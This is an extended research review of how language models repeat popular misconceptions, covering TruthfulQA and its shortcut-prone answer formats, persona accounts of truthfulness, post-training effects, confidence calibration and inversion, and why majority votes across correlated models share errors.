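*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of these errors, introduced the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. It contrasts these falsehoods with errors caused by a failure to learn. When asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14,812 (the product is 152,643), an error it would not have learned from its training text. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis, a common false belief that the model could have learned from that text.

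Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. They tried one batch on the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, and kept the 437 questions that it didn't consistently get right. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

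The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. One person, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet, was truthful on 94%, which shows that the questions are answerable. But Lin and colleagues didn't poll the public, so we can't assume that most people would answer the questions wrongly. Most people would probably answer many of them correctly, including one about how to defend yourself against a vampire.

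The surprising result was that larger models did worse. These are the scores of four sizes of GPT-3 with the standard prompt:

| Parameters | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues called this pattern *inverse scaling*. It is expected from the training objective, because a larger model fits its training text better, including the parts that are false.

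The last column of the table shows that the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose slightly with model size and then stayed level. Small models therefore scored higher on truthfulness partly because more of their answers were true but uninformative. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, in which the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed answers and evasive answers were impossible.

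Another worry is that the largest GPT-3 model looks worse than the smaller ones because Lin and colleagues chose over half of the questions from ones it had failed. On the 380 questions they did not test on it beforehand, the average truth score was 0.38 for the smallest model, 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 0.28 for the largest. The score still falls as models grow, but it does not fall further at the largest size. GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models that they did not use to choose the questions, also got worse with size.

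Lin and colleagues inferred that the models' false answers were imitative, but did not count how often each answer appeared in the training text. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. Imitation is therefore the most likely explanation, and the wording of the questions was not the main problem.

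GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions after the "helpful" prompt and on 12.5% after a "harmful" one that encouraged falsehoods, with the same parameters in both cases. This fits the idea that a model's answer depends on the kind of document it seems to be continuing. But much of the gain from the helpful prompt came from noncommittal answers. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% with the standard prompt to 21% with the helpful one.

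### What became of inverse scaling

The trend began to reverse within a year or so. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences, and Gopher, for which DeepMind filtered the training text more heavily for quality. Among the largest of these models, truthfulness rose with size again, but so slowly that a straight-line extrapolation, which Lin and colleagues rightly doubted, put an InstructGPT with 10²⁰ parameters at only 48% on the multiple-choice version.

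Four years later, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom helped create the test, revisited it in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They report that the most capable models now often score highest. Inverse scaling no longer seems to hold even for *base models*, which have had pretraining but no post-training, although the researchers are less sure of this for open-ended answers. They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, probably performed close to human level.

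The trend changed even though the training objective did not. Developers may have improved the training text by selecting it more carefully, or larger models may be better at telling questions that call for a fact from questions that call for a superstition. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Scores from 2026 are hard to interpret. The best result on one public leaderboard in May was 66.9%, for an IBM model with only 8 billion parameters, which suggests that the leaderboard leaves out most of the strongest models. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) compares that score with the 68.9% reached by a simple statistical classifier that never sees the questions.

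### Guessing the answers without the questions

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA gave one right answer and several wrong ones, many of them paraphrases of each other. If two options are "A broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck" and "Bad luck will follow you for seven years", neither can be the only right answer, so a test-taker can eliminate both. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, showed that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without using the question.

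Evans and colleagues responded with a version that has two options, one true and one false, which they tried to match in length and format. They also argued that models hadn't been using the old shortcuts much, because nearly all of them scored higher with two options than with several. This is weak evidence, because guessing alone earns 50% with two options and 20% or less with five or six, so scores should rise even if some models lose a shortcut. The close correlation they found between scores on the two versions is more reassuring, at least about how the models rank.

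The new version has shortcuts too. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on half of the pairs, showing it the two options but not the question. It chose correctly on 83% of the other half. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier is much cruder and uses only six features, including an answer's length, hedging and negations. Negations matter most. According to the paper's project page, *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

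The right answer to a question that invites a misconception is often "no", and this is partly unavoidable. But a model that has learned to answer "no" to anything that sounds like folklore will score well whether or not it has learned the facts. Namjoo and colleagues demonstrate this problem with 131 new questions on which the false answer, rather than the true one, contains the negations and hedges. They had trained a Llama model to classify TruthfulQA answers, and it was right on only 27% of the new questions, far below chance.

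These results show what a system can learn to exploit when it is trained on the answers, but they don't prove that ordinary chat models rely on such cues. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the most predictable pairs, their classifier did little better than chance on the remaining 476 of 790, and 14 models ranked in nearly the same order as before. TruthfulQA therefore still gives some indication of which of two models repeats fewer myths, though a score of 80% doesn't mean that a model knows the truth about 80% of the myths it was tested on.

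### Truthful and untruthful kinds of writer

Training a model to answer some questions truthfully can make it more truthful on others. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained Alpaca, an early open chat model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, the share of truthful answers, as scored by an automatic judge, rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. This suggests that models do more than repeat the most common answer, because if that were all they did, training them on the truth about knuckle cracking shouldn't change what they say about the weather.

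Joshi and colleagues propose that the training text comes from groups of similar writers. Some groups, such as news agencies and scientific bodies, are usually right, and others are usually wrong. A model that can identify which group wrote a text can predict that text better, and it can then do the same on new subjects. On this account, the extra training taught Alpaca to answer as a reliable writer would, rather than teaching it new facts.

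They also found a hint of this inside the model. A simple classifier that read Alpaca's internal activations predicted better than chance whether an answer would be truthful, before the model had begun to answer. It scored about 65%, where 100% is perfect.

To test where the ability comes from, Joshi and colleagues trained very small models on invented arithmetic. Each operation had a true meaning and a false one, and each imaginary writer tended to use one or the other. When some writers were truthful across all operations, the model could answer truthfully for such a writer on an operation it had never seen that writer use. It couldn't do this reliably when each writer was truthful about some operations and not others. The model's activations also contained both the true and false answers to a problem, whichever it was about to give. If large models work the same way, a model that gives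 Sydney as Australia's capital may still have Canberra in its activations.

The Alpaca results may have a simpler explanation. Many true answers in TruthfulQA begin with "no", so the training may have taught the model to deny things. Joshi and colleagues acknowledged this pattern and tested their models on a separate set of 83 misconceptions. On that set, training on the truth raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on falsehoods clearly lowered it, to 31%. The evidence is therefore weakest for the most important claim about truthfulness, that it transfers to questions from a different source.

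The theory also requires false statements to cluster. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in news articles whose events annotators had labeled as certainly true, certainly false or uncertain. Of the events labeled certainly true or certainly false, about 2.1% were false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if false events were spread at random. This support is weaker than it looks, because such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A "false" event may be one that the article correctly says did not take place.

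Ravfogel and colleagues also built a small model that reads two statements in a row, which are usually both true or both random. It first memorized the facts. Later it learned to tell whether the first statement was true, and became less confident about the second when the first was not true. In this setup, however, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often for a given subject. If 70% of the text said Sydney was Australia's capital, a model of this kind would classify Sydney as true.

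Distinguishing between kinds of writer can help a model only when the reliable ones get the question right. Encyclopedias correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, so a model that imitates them will say Canberra even if a larger number of forum posts say Sydney. If careful writers share the popular error, a model that imitates them will repeat it. Joshi and colleagues accept a version of this limit, since they define truth as what most experts in a field agree on and don't expect models to generalize where the training text contains no truthful statements.

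### What post-training changes

Post-training makes models repeat fewer common misconceptions. Evans and colleagues found that base models score well below chat models on TruthfulQA, even when the two do equally well on tests of general ability, and they attribute most of the difference to post-training. They divide performance on the benchmark into background knowledge, which comes from pretraining, and a "truthful orientation", which comes largely from post-training. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human or AI feedback reduced conspiracy theories and misconceptions.

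This is easier to understand if the pretrained model already gives the true answer some probability. In the Australian example, post-training only has to raise the probability of Canberra from 0.3 to above 0.5. It can do this for many questions at once by making the model write like a reference work, without having to supply each fact.

The evidence comes from famous misconceptions, for which developers can look up the right answer and raters have often heard the correction. Suppose instead that 70 of 100 raters believe Sydney is the capital of Australia and don't check. Most raters will prefer the answer "Sydney", and training on their preferences will make that answer more likely, even if the pretrained model favored Canberra. A test made of well-documented myths can't detect this, because it includes only errors that somebody has already corrected.

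Developers could also train models to decline to answer when their confidence is low. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that declines. They suggest telling the model to answer only above a stated level of confidence and penalizing errors to match. At a 90% threshold, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that gives Sydney a 70% probability would have an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 if it answered, so it should decline. This prevents the false answer but doesn't produce the true one. It also fails if the text is more one-sided, because a model that gives Sydney 95% would have an expected score of 0.5 for that answer.

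## Is a language model also surer of the wrong answer?

Suppose a model answers the Australian question 20 times, saying Sydney 16 times and Canberra 4 times. Its sampling agreement is 80% for Sydney and 20% for Canberra. On a question with two options, the answer the model usually gives has the higher agreement by definition, so this measure shows confidence inversion on every such question the model usually gets wrong.

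Koriat's students typed their confidence separately from their answers, so those who said Sydney could have typed lower numbers than those who said Canberra, and arithmetic did not guarantee the result. Researchers can test a model the same way by asking for its stated confidence each time it answers. The model shows inversion if it states 75% when it answers Sydney and 65% when it answers Canberra, but not if it states 75% and 85%, even though its sampling agreement is 80% and 20% in both cases. Researchers can also sort the questions by how people answer them. The model may get most of the questions that people usually miss right, so higher agreement behind its wrong answers would then be a real finding.

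Sampling agreement is still informative across questions. A researcher can compare how often a model's samples agree on questions where its usual answer is right and on questions where it is wrong, and the result isn't determined by arithmetic. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows when high agreement rules out an error. If a model's wrong answers always split evenly between two alternatives, no wrong answer can have more than half of the samples, so agreement above 50% proves that the usual answer is right. If every wrong answer is the same, no level of agreement below 100% proves this. On questions that the tested models usually missed, the leading wrong answer typically took between two-thirds and three-quarters of all the wrong samples, which falls between these two cases.

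### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run Koriat's experiment on language models. Doing so would mean grouping questions by how people answer them, then comparing a model's confidence in its right and wrong answers within each group. Several studies include parts of this design. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) compares models' errors on Japanese quiz questions with the share of people who answered correctly, but it covers errors rather than confidence. On one question that 67% of people got right, GPT-4o answered "torch" instead of "lantern".

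In *GRACE* (2025), which compares people's and models' confidence on the same quiz questions, models were more overconfident than people when wrong and relatively underconfident when right. Models' confidence therefore differed less between right and wrong answers than people's did, though models could still have been more confident when right. The questions had to be clear to people, which probably excludes many that would mislead them. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) has 2,046 people's ratings of everyday statements and the probabilities that 35 models gave to "yes" and "no". These data can show whether models give higher probabilities to more popular answers, but not whether those answers are correct.

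Researchers need to poll people and test models on the same questions, because a claim listed as a "common myth" may be one that most people reject. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, tested models on 50 popular myths about psychology, and the models endorsed significantly fewer of them than people do. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) found that models endorsed myths about autism more often than people did, 44.8% of the time compared with 36.2%. Compared with people, models did worst on claims that most people reject, such as the claim that autistic people have no empathy, which only 15.2% of people accepted. Models did better than people on widely debunked claims, such as the claim that screen use causes autism.

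A proper test would start with several hundred two-option questions, some with a popular false answer and some with a popular true one. Researchers would put each question to a few hundred people who couldn't look up the answer, and classify the question by their responses. They would ask each model every question twice, once with the options in each order, and ask for its confidence in a separate prompt. They would also record answer probabilities where the developer discloses them. For each model and each class of question, they would compare the model's average confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones.

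They would also have to match the classes for difficulty, since a model might be worse at judging its answers on any question it often gets wrong. Koriat matched them by the size of the majority. For a model, the equivalent would be to match questions it gets wrong equally often.

Researchers need to check the answer key carefully. Meyer and colleagues put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and checked by hand every answer that automatic scoring marked wrong. Of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors, 4 were right answers and 1 concerned a disputed question, the origin of French fries. In one case the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer, eight, was correct. If a key contains a popular mistake, a model that confidently gives the true answer will be scored as confidently wrong. Researchers would then find a spurious inversion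 on the questions where they expect one.

The test would also need many wrong answers. Koriat's gamma of −0.24 on consensually wrong questions corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.38 if we ignore ties. For an inversion of that size to be two standard errors from chance, the test would need about 260 such questions if the model is right on 90% of them, and about 90 if it is right on half. Koriat had only 13 such questions, but 41 people answered them. Testing many models would help in the same way, although models that make the same mistakes add less evidence than an equal number of people.

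Sorting the questions by models' answers as well as people's would show what confidence follows. This table gives the answer that should receive more confidence under each of three hypotheses:

| Most people are | Most models are | Confidence follows truth | Confidence follows popularity among people | Confidence follows popularity among models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right answer | Right answer | Right answer |
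| Right | Wrong | Right answer | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right answer | Wrong answer | Right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |

The middle two rows matter most. Suppose most people say Australia's capital is Sydney and most models say Canberra. The few models that say Sydney should be unusually confident if confidence follows popularity among people, but unusually hesitant if it follows popularity among models. Koriat's theory, applied directly to models, would predict hesitation, because it ties confidence to popularity among respondents who draw on the same pool of considerations.

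### Popular wrong answers

The best evidence on whether popularity makes models confident in wrong answers comes from *Popular but Wrong*, by Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025). They tested six models, including ChatGPT, on about 26,000 facts about who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured a name's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it, and the link between two names by how many Wikipedia articles mention both. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

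Among ChatGPT's wrong answers about films, those with a stronger link to the question tended to have higher probabilities, with a correlation of 0.50 after allowing for the other measures of popularity. For songs, the correlation was 0.66. The other five models showed the same pattern more weakly, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.46. We would expect this if a model's confidence in an answer depended partly on how often its training text mentions that answer alongside the subject of the question.

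The pattern is less clear where wrong answers are most alike. When ChatGPT got a birthplace wrong, it tended to name a famous city. The typical wrong city had articles in 186 Wikipedia editions, compared with 75 for the typical right one. Only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct, compared with 79% of its wrong answers for films. Birthplace questions therefore come closest to having a shared popular error, but popularity hardly predicted how confident ChatGPT was when it got them wrong, and the small correlation with the city's own popularity was negative. For films, the typical wrong director was less famous than the right one, so the claim that models err toward popular names fits some kinds of question much better than others.

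Right answers still had higher probabilities overall. AUROC averaged 0.84 across models and subjects, although the average confidence in wrong answers was 77%. An overall AUROC can hide an inversion on a minority of questions, as the figures for Koriat's students did. To check for one here, we would need the AUROC for the questions whose most popular answer is wrong. These results are only correlations, so something else could explain both the popularity of an answer and the confidence in it.

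### Errors that a model repeats

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined sampling agreement on a much larger scale. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times on each of their questions, producing 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Agreement and correctness were positively correlated in every comparison, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

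On GPQA, the largest model agreed with itself most and had the weakest correlation:

| Model | Average agreement | Usual answer right | Correlation of agreement with being right | Wrong when agreement is at least 80% | Confidently wrong in every student's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 0.35 | 36% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.20 | 48% | 28% |

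A model is "confidently wrong" on a question here if at least 80% of its samples agreed and no more than 30% were right. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions for every student who ran them, although an average of only 2.5 students ran each question with each model. These errors recurred with different prompts. But Ding suspects that some of the questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

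Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding reran 48 of the questions with the options shuffled. The share on which GPT-4.1 mini's usual answer was right fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same usual answer under every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. If a model keeps choosing option C because of its position or label, its high agreement is not evidence that it believes the answer. A test for inversion should therefore present the options in more than one order.

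None of this establishes confidence inversion. The correlations are positive, so answers with higher agreement are still more likely to be right. On the questions that GPT-4.1 repeatedly missed, agreement among its samples necessarily favored the wrong answer, and nobody had sorted the questions by how people answer them. Ding's audit shows that agreement of 80% or more can be poor evidence that an answer is right.

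Stated confidence can be low even when agreement is high. Meyer and colleagues found that all three fresh samples agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine genuine errors and two of Claude's eight. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude, while the models' stated confidence did much better, at 0.96 and 0.94. Stated confidence therefore tended to be higher for right answers, the opposite of inversion, but 17 errors are too few to conclude much about questions with a popular false answer.

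The advantage of stated confidence may not extend to harder questions. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that GPT-4.1 mini's sampling agreement correlated with correctness at 0.31 and its stated confidence at 0.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stated confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same fixed answers in two other ways, 4% to 9% of them crossed an 80% confidence threshold.

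### Overconfidence on hard questions

Most studies of model confidence ask only whether it exceeds accuracy. As with Koriat's students, such an excess doesn't by itself show inversion.

Michael and colleagues measured overconfidence in a preregistered study, meaning they committed to their analyses in advance. Across eleven models and several sets of questions, average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. Models were overconfident on difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading questions, where they did well.

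Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect*, and people show it too. It arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, Michael and colleagues had models guess the age at which a person of a given sex, who had already reached a given age, would die. The models also gave the probability that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers compared these probabilities with official US life tables. The models were less confident about narrower margins, but not by enough. Their average confidence was 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, where the true probability was 92.0%, and 34.2% for a margin of one year, where the true probability was 9.6%.

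A question that most people get wrong is by definition hard for people, so the hard-easy effect alone would make them overconfident on it. The same would be true of models on questions that most models get wrong. We should expect the gap between average confidence and accuracy to increase on such questions for any respondent who can't fully tell how hard a question is. But the effect doesn't imply that respondents are more confident in their wrong answers to these questions than in their right ones.

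Models may be worse than people at telling when they are likely to be wrong. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models' confidence is less sensitive to question difficulty than people's. It also found that telling a model to act as an expert raised its confidence but had little effect on its performance. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that people rated nearly 35% of their own answers as fifty-fifty, while models' ratings were much less nuanced. These findings concern calibration and don't show whether models give higher confidence ratings to their right or wrong answers on misleading questions.

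### Confidence as commitment

If a model's stated confidence isn't a good estimate of whether its answer is right, it may measure something else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose between giving it to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know". Kumaran didn't mention this choice in the first stage.

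In four models that did not reason before answering, stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When models used verbal labels for their confidence, the AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for predicting that choice than for predicting correctness. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for answer probability. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability explained, the rest still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer but hardly predicted whether the answer was right.

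Similarly, Koriat's students were surer of answers that they later repeated. If a model is strongly committed to a popular false answer, a measure of commitment will be high when it should be low. But in Kumaran's data, the models tended to be more committed to right answers. Every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on both sets of questions, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. Across all the questions, stated confidence was therefore a weak guide to the truth rather than a misleading one.

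In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) looked for differences between kinds of question by asking 20 models whether they could answer questions from six tests, then checking whether they could. Confidence and performance were related mainly because models agreed about the very easy and very hard questions. The relationship collapsed when Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which all the models agreed.

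That result is like the near-zero gamma Koriat found where people had no clear favorite. The models also succeeded in predicting that they would fail on the hardest questions, which is some evidence against inversion there. But models can all get a question wrong without favoring the same wrong answer. It is easier to tell that an advanced mathematics problem is hard than to notice that "Sydney" is wrong, because the problem looks difficult and the question about Australia doesn't.

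### Two reports of inverted confidence

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports that four small open models stated higher confidence when their answers were false. The AUROC of their stated confidence ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, well below chance. The experiments compared questions about ordinary facts with questions that had no answer, such as those about nonexistent people and fictional diseases. The models were moderately confident about the facts and more confident when they made up plausible answers.

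This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on stated confidence to detect fabrication, but it isn't the reversal that Koriat found. Most people have no belief about a syndrome that Mason and Anand made up. A model could also be correct on those questions only by declining to answer, so the comparison is largely between two kinds of question, not between right and wrong answers to the same kind.

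*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) offers a closer parallel. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, wrote short answers to "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Lee showed the answers to six models and asked them to match each one to its writer's age and sex. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old wrote about wanting season tickets to a hockey team. Guessing age from writing style therefore led to the wrong match, much as guessing from fame leads to the wrong Australian city.

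With no information about where the answers came from, the models performed very differently:

| Model | Matches right | Average stated confidence | Share of trials with the 17-year-old's answer matched wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% |

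Guessing would give 33%. In five of the six models, confidence across the four versions of the matching task was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong matches. This is the closest result to confidence inversion in models that were at or near the frontier in mid-2026, but it comes from repeated trials with only three pieces of writing, so a model's confidence in its wrong matches may depend on something peculiar to one piece. Lee also didn't ask people to do the task, so we don't know whether most people would make the same mistake.

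The differences between models are informative even with so few texts. Claude Fable 5 made few errors and was underconfident by 27 points, while DeepSeek V4 was overconfident by 65 points, so a single average for language models would describe neither. A question designed to mislead also need not be consensually wrong for models, since three of the six recognized the teenager's writing at least half the time.

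### Effects of post-training and reasoning

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used agreement between sampled answers to test whether pretrained models are calibrated, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but models post-trained with reinforcement learning often weren't.

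Their explanation adds a condition to the earlier account of why pretraining produces calibration. Training should correct a mismatch between agreement and accuracy if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. But if the model can't distinguish misleading questions from ordinary ones with the same agreement, training corrects its confidence only for the group as a whole, and the model can be calibrated on the group while being badly overconfident on the misleading questions.

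*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 points and the average gap between answer probability and accuracy by about 16 points. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, that gap grew from 6 points to 42.

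Some of the excess confidence depends on whether the answer is presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answers, either as their own or as a user's, and asked how likely each was to be right. The models' confidence was on average 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Like Kumaran's results, this suggests that stated confidence partly reflects commitment to an answer already given.

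Post-training can worsen calibration without causing inversion. Suppose a base model answers two questions, each with two options, and gives its answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. If post-training squares and rescales the probabilities, as a lower temperature would, they become 0.69 and 0.94. Both rise but their order stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. Inversion would require post-training to raise confidence in wrong answers by more than in right ones. Training on the preferences of raters who share a false belief might do that. The comparisons of base and post-trained models don't test this possibility, because they use MMLU, whose questions cover academic subjects and aren't sorted by popular belief.

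The effect of reasoning depends on the measure. In the life-expectancy task, the five reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested had an average calibration error of 4 points, compared with 15 for the six chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. But the two groups also differed in size and maker, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Ding compared GPT-4.1 mini with and without instructions to reason. Among its GPQA answers with at least 80% agreement, 28% were wrong with reasoning and 39% without.

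Nakkiran and colleagues, however, found that base models were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned. Their theory predicts this, because a model can't predict its answer before working through the problem. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a 2026 review, also cites evidence that long reasoning can improve performance while making self-assessment less accurate. Kumaran's distinction between commitment and correctness persisted in four reasoning models. So even when reasoning prevents some errors, a model's confidence may not reliably show which of its answers are still wrong.

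More reasoning may help most when the model already has the facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asks models to choose between two candidates and uses two separate questions to check whether they know the facts the choice requires. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly, it chose the wrong candidate 19% of the time with low reasoning effort and 2.6% of the time with high effort. More reasoning might likewise help a model that has learned that the parliament is in Canberra to correct "Sydney" as Australia's capital. Models were usually less confident in wrong choices than in right ones, although one DeepSeek model was about equally confident in both at low effort.

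### Mistaking a true belief for a myth

A model could also make the reverse error and confidently deny a popular belief that is true. For example, the belief that crickets chirp faster in warm weather sounds like folklore but is correct. Post-training that teaches a model to reject familiar myths might lead it to reject this belief too. No published study appears to have measured how often models make this error, or how confident they are when they do.

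Tests of common misconceptions detect this error poorly, because denying the belief is so often the right answer. Namjoo and colleagues encountered this problem when they used a language model to write false answers in the style of a debunking. In their instructions, they warned the model about denials that are true, such as the statement that the Great Wall of China isn't visible from the Moon. Mason and Anand included some true but implausible facts, such as the cube shape of wombat droppings, and models stated moderate confidence about them. Those facts are surprising rather than widely believed, so they don't test whether a model distrusts common beliefs.

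The test proposed above could cover this error by including true beliefs that sound like folklore. Researchers would first poll people to confirm that most accept these beliefs, then compare a model's confidence when it accepts them with its confidence when it denies them. These questions would be consensually correct for people, so if the model were more confident in its denials, its confidence would be inverted in a way that people's normally isn't.

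## Why do repeated samples and different models share the same mistake?

Taking the most common of many answers removes errors that differ from one answer to the next, but not errors that the answers share. This applies whether someone asks one model the Australian question 101 times or asks 101 models once each.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if *p* is above one-half and 0 if *p* is below it.

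With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation gives these results for larger groups:

| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
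|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 21.3% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies the theorem to people who consult several AI models, but only for models that are right more than half the time. On a question that is consensually wrong for the models, each additional model makes the vote less likely to be right, as the last column shows.

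Repeated samples from one model fit the theorem closely, because each is drawn independently from the same probabilities. If a model answers Sydney 60% of the time, Sydney will win a vote among 101 samples about 98% of the time. The samples share a mistake even though none of them influences the others. With more than two options, Canberra can still win with only 40% of the samples, provided that the errors are spread out enough that no wrong answer gets as many votes.

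### What correlation does to a vote

A model that is right 60% of the time on a test is more likely to be right on some questions than on others. Suppose that models are right 80% of the time on two-thirds of the questions and 20% of the time on the other third, and that they answer each question independently. Their average accuracy is 60%. A majority of 101 models will be right on almost all of the first group and almost none of the second, or about 67% of the questions overall. If each model had a 60% chance of being right on every question, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

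In this example, if one model gets a question wrong, the question probably belongs to the second group, so the other models are likely to be wrong too. The correlation between any two models' results, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, is 0.33.

Correlation also makes a unanimous vote less reliable. Five independent voters who are each correct 60% of the time are all correct on 7.8% of questions and all wrong on 1.0%, so a unanimous answer is correct 88% of the time. In the example with two groups of questions, five models are all correct on 21.9% and all wrong on 10.9%, so a unanimous answer is correct only 67% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues point out that the two kinds of unanimity look identical to the user.

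A common way to express the loss is the effective number of voters,

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where *n* is the actual number and *r* is the correlation between any two voters' errors.

| Correlation | 3 voters | 15 voters | 101 voters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 | 101 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.33 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each voter's error has variance σ², the average of *n* independent errors has variance σ²/n, while the average of *n* errors with pairwise correlation r has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent voters whose average would have the same variance as the average of the correlated errors. This assumes that all voters' errors are equally variable, that every pair has the same correlation, and that all votes count equally.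 The formula leaves out any bias the voters share, since it describes only how much the average varies.

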